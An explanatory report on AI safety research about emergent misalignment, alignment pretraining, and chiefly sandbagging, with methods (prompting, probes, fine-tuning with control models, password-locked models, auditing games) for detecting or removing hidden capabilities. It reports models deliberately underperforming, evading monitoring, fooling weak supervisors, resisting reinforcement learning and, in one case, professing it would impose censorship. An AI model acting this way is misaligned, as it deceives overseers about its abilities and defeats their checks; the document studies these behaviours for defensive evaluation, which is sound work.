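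Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that later fine-tuning on harmless data can hide emergent misalignment from general tests, even though the model still misbehaves on prompts that resemble the original training data. Mixing harmless data into the bad data or using inoculation prompting can have the same effect. Developers who retrain a model should therefore also test it on prompts like those in the original training data.

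Prevention might start earlier, with the characters a model learns in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was machine-written documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. Each test question offered two actions, such as making a successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Only some of the questions had matching documents in the training text.

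| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the benefit lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen the good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This fits the other evidence that training on documents can instil values, though choosing between two written options is a much easier test than acting well over a long task.

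Earlier training on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models separately on bad medical, risky financial and reckless sports advice, and every model became misaligned each time. None was consistently more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs wrote that as ruler of the world it would impose absolute censorship.

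The example of the engineer and the saboteur suggests why. If documents about good AIs cut the saboteur's starting probability from 1% to 0.1%, two flawed answers would still raise it to 71%, and three would raise it to 99%. A training set like the one with insecure code contains thousands of flawed answers. Changing what the bad examples imply, as an inoculation prompt does, should therefore help more than lowering the starting probability. Tice and colleagues leave open whether documents in pretraining could have a similar effect.

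## Telling a missing ability from a hidden one, and choosing how to intervene

Suppose a developer tests how well a new model finds security flaws in software, and it scores 5%. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but need a clearer prompt or a few examples to show it. Safety training may have suppressed the skill. Or the model may recognise the test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

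To find out which of the four explanations is correct, the developer can try better prompts, use a linear probe to look for relevant information, and fine-tune the model briefly on correct answers. Each explanation predicts different results.

| Explanation | Better prompting | Linear probe | Brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Little or no gain | Finds little | Slow gain |
| Not yet elicited | Often a large gain | Often finds the answer | Fast gain |
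| Suppressed by training | A gain if the prompt gets past the suppression | Often finds the answer | Fast gain |
| Withheld by the model | A gain only if the prompt stops the model from withholding | Often finds the answer, and perhaps signs of deception | Usually a fast gain, unless the model resists training |

Prompting can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt might exist. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't, because it supplies the ability.

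Probes have a different weakness. A probe may show that a model recognises a flawed line of code, but finding that line in a large program is much harder.

Suppression and withholding look similar in the table, but an earlier copy of the model can help distinguish them. If the model did well before safety training and badly afterwards, the training is the likely cause. If the score instead depends on whether the prompt looks like a test, the model is probably sandbagging. The two can also overlap. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could accidentally cause sandbagging, for example by training a model to stop refusing openly, which might teach it to underperform quietly instead.

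### Fine-tuning as a test

Supervised fine-tuning is the most widely used way to recover a hidden ability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The main problem with this method is that it can teach the model an ability it didn't already have. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

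Fine-tuning on a single example can teach a model to pass a test. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned several models on one successful game of noughts and crosses, and most of them then scored close to 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by copying the moves it had seen. The training had taught the models one winning game, so their scores don't show how well they could play before.

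A control model helps separate the two effects. Ideally, it has the same design and general ability as the suspect model but has never had the skill in question. The developer trains both on the same examples with the same settings and regularly tests them on new problems.

Suppose both models start at 5% on the security test. The suspect reaches 60% after 50 steps, while the control needs 5,000 steps and has reached only 6% by step 50. The same examples therefore raised the control's score by 1 point and the suspect's by 55, so nearly all of the suspect's gain probably came from abilities it already had.

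The suspect model might just learn faster in general. To check, the developer could teach both models a skill that neither can already have, such as a newly invented programming language. If the suspect takes 1,000 steps and the control takes 2,000, the suspect generally learns about twice as fast. At that rate, it should have needed about 2,500 steps on the security test, which is still 50 times more than the 50 it took.

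A smaller difference would be harder to interpret. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, the model learned identifiers sooner when it already partly knew them. A suspect model that needs 1,500 steps may therefore have only part of the skill, while one that needs about 5,000 probably lacked it. Even from a very fast gain, we can't tell whether the skill was suppressed, withheld or only needed a better prompt.

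The hard part is finding a control. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on filtered text, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. A smaller model that developers already trust is cheaper, but it may learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to the skill. For separate facts, Deeb and Roger's test doesn't need a second model, because training on some facts can't teach a model unrelated ones.

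### Models trained to hide what they can do

Researchers can check these methods on models whose hidden abilities they know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

In programming and mathematics, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject where no ability was hidden worked poorly, so a developer has to train on the kind of task where the model is underperforming.

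Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but often fell well short of its own hidden ability. Reinforcement learning needed no examples, but it worked only if the locked model's ordinary answers were sometimes right.

The locks were also fairly shallow, since the researchers had added them to finished models. In a toy experiment with 18-million-parameter models, those trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, still far fewer than teaching the skill again would take.

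Taylor and colleagues made the test more realistic by turning it into a game. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to find them. One of the two, Cedar, had 70 billion parameters and imitated an 8-billion-parameter model so well that its mistakes looked genuine. Before the blue team could train the models, it classified only one of the five correctly and named Cedar as the only model safe to deploy.

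Prompting misled the blue team because it often raised the scores of honest models more than Cedar's. Probes for deception picked out Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits the red team had added to other models, such as using double negatives.

Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, though the blue team ran out of time during the game and the second model was tested afterward. But some honest models improved too. The small trusted model that the blue team used for comparison gained 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks, so a gain of that size elsewhere was poor evidence of sandbagging. The second sandbagger gained about 35 points on hacking challenges, while its password raised its score by only 13, so training had apparently added to the hidden skill as well as revealing it.

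Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removal may be enough for a developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend doing this kind of training without first checking whether the model is sandbagging.

Methods that add no information about the task would avoid the teaching problem. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that random changes to a sandbagging model's weights often raise its score, whereas they make ordinary models worse. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that noise injection failed on all eleven locked models tested, but that adjusting the models' activations to match those from honest answers recovered nearly all of the hidden performance.

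Intervening is harder when a model is better at a task than anyone who could write examples or check its answers. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) studied this case by using weaker models to supervise a sandbagging gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. RL alone mostly taught the model to fool its supervisor. Supervised fine-tuning followed by RL worked much better, because fine-tuning got the model to attempt correct answers, which RL could then reward.

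With the weakest supervisor, fine-tuning alone recovered 40% of the model's performance on olympiad mathematics, according to the news site The Decoder. Adding RL raised this to 88%. But when the model could distinguish training from ordinary use, the combination recovered only 36%, because the model could answer well in training and sandbag again afterwards.

A model can also resist RL by avoiding the good answers that training would reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) trained models that successfully resisted RL this way.

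In all of these experiments, researchers created the sandbagging themselves. If a model started sandbagging without being made to, its hidden abilities might be harder to recover. The training methods in *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* recovered hidden performance mainly by making the model worse at following instructions, including the one to sandbag. That wouldn't help with a model that sandbags without instructions.

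### Estimating the worst case

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer may care more about whether an attacker with realistic resources could obtain an ability than about whether that ability is hidden or absent. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that a fine-tuning test might teach the model the ability instead of revealing it, because an attacker can teach the model too.

OpenAI took this approach before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a technically skilled attacker who has millions of dollars' worth of computing power but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's RL methods to remove the model's refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

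Testing only the released version would have been a mistake, as the biology results show. The released model scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but after the training it scored above the approximate human expert baseline of 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI compared the trained model with o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, the trained model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model.

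Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model hadn't refused the tests, so training had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from general problems such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Every version scored below o3 on hacking challenges, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The comparison with other open models was cautious because the researchers didn't give those models the same training and so probably underestimated them. But the study may have underestimated gpt-oss too, because the training sets were small and the researchers didn't try to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. Attackers will also have better methods later, and the weights will still be available.

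Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each release is slightly more dangerous than the last, all of them can pass while the total risk keeps growing.

### Elicitation before a release

Developers who plan to keep a model's weights private also test it without its refusals. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports testing whether a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, could run an influence campaign. This version was well below the level needed to run one autonomously, and the fully trained version refused. The helpful-only result is evidence that the model lacked the ability, which a refusal alone could not show. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in this kind of test for Claude Mythos 5.1.

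But testing a helpful-only version doesn't rule out sandbagging. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, training against refusals did nothing to restore the sandbagging models' scores. A low score from a helpful-only model is much stronger evidence that the ability is missing if the developer has also fine-tuned the model on the task.

A high score is easier to act on than a low one because it shows the model has the ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model.

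Astra also makes sandbagging a practical concern. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on tests without detection when researchers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that this result came largely from tests that pushed the model to do so. It is evidence that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so by choice. Even so, developers can't rely on such a model's written reasoning to tell whether a low score reflects its real ability.

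### Matching the intervention to the aim

**Refusal** suits a model available only through an interface, because users can't retrain it and the developer can add other defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes combining refusals with misuse classifiers and later detection of abuse. Developers should test the whole system by attacking it repeatedly with disguised requests, and should also count how many harmless requests it blocks.

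A developer who releases a model's weights needs a stronger method, such as filtering the pretraining data or distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one. To test the protection, the developer can fine-tune both the model and a control that never had the unwanted skill on that skill. If the protection worked, the two should learn at about the same speed. The developer should also measure how well the model performs when the prompt supplies the missing information, because filtering alone doesn't stop the model from using it.

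A filter can remove a lot of text on a subject and still not prevent the model from learning it. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related data in gpt-oss's pretraining, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. The remaining half was probably enough to learn from.

**Training on documents** is a good way to add facts or influence values. To test facts, one can check whether the model can use them in tasks that don't mention them, and can answer questions about them in both directions (from A to B and from B to A). To test values, one can observe how the model acts in realistic situations unlike those in the documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gets a clearer answer by training two copies on opposite claims.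 If both copies act the same way, the documents probably changed only what the model says about the subject.

**Constrained updates**, such as smaller steps and penalties for moving away from the old model's answers, protect existing skills while a model learns something new. To check them, the developer should test old skills question by question before and after training, and also measure progress on the new task. Similarly, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner judge each safety training method by how much it reduces a fault such as deception and how much general ability it preserves.

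A developer who combines these interventions has to repeat the checks on the final model, because each round of training can weaken the effects of earlier ones.
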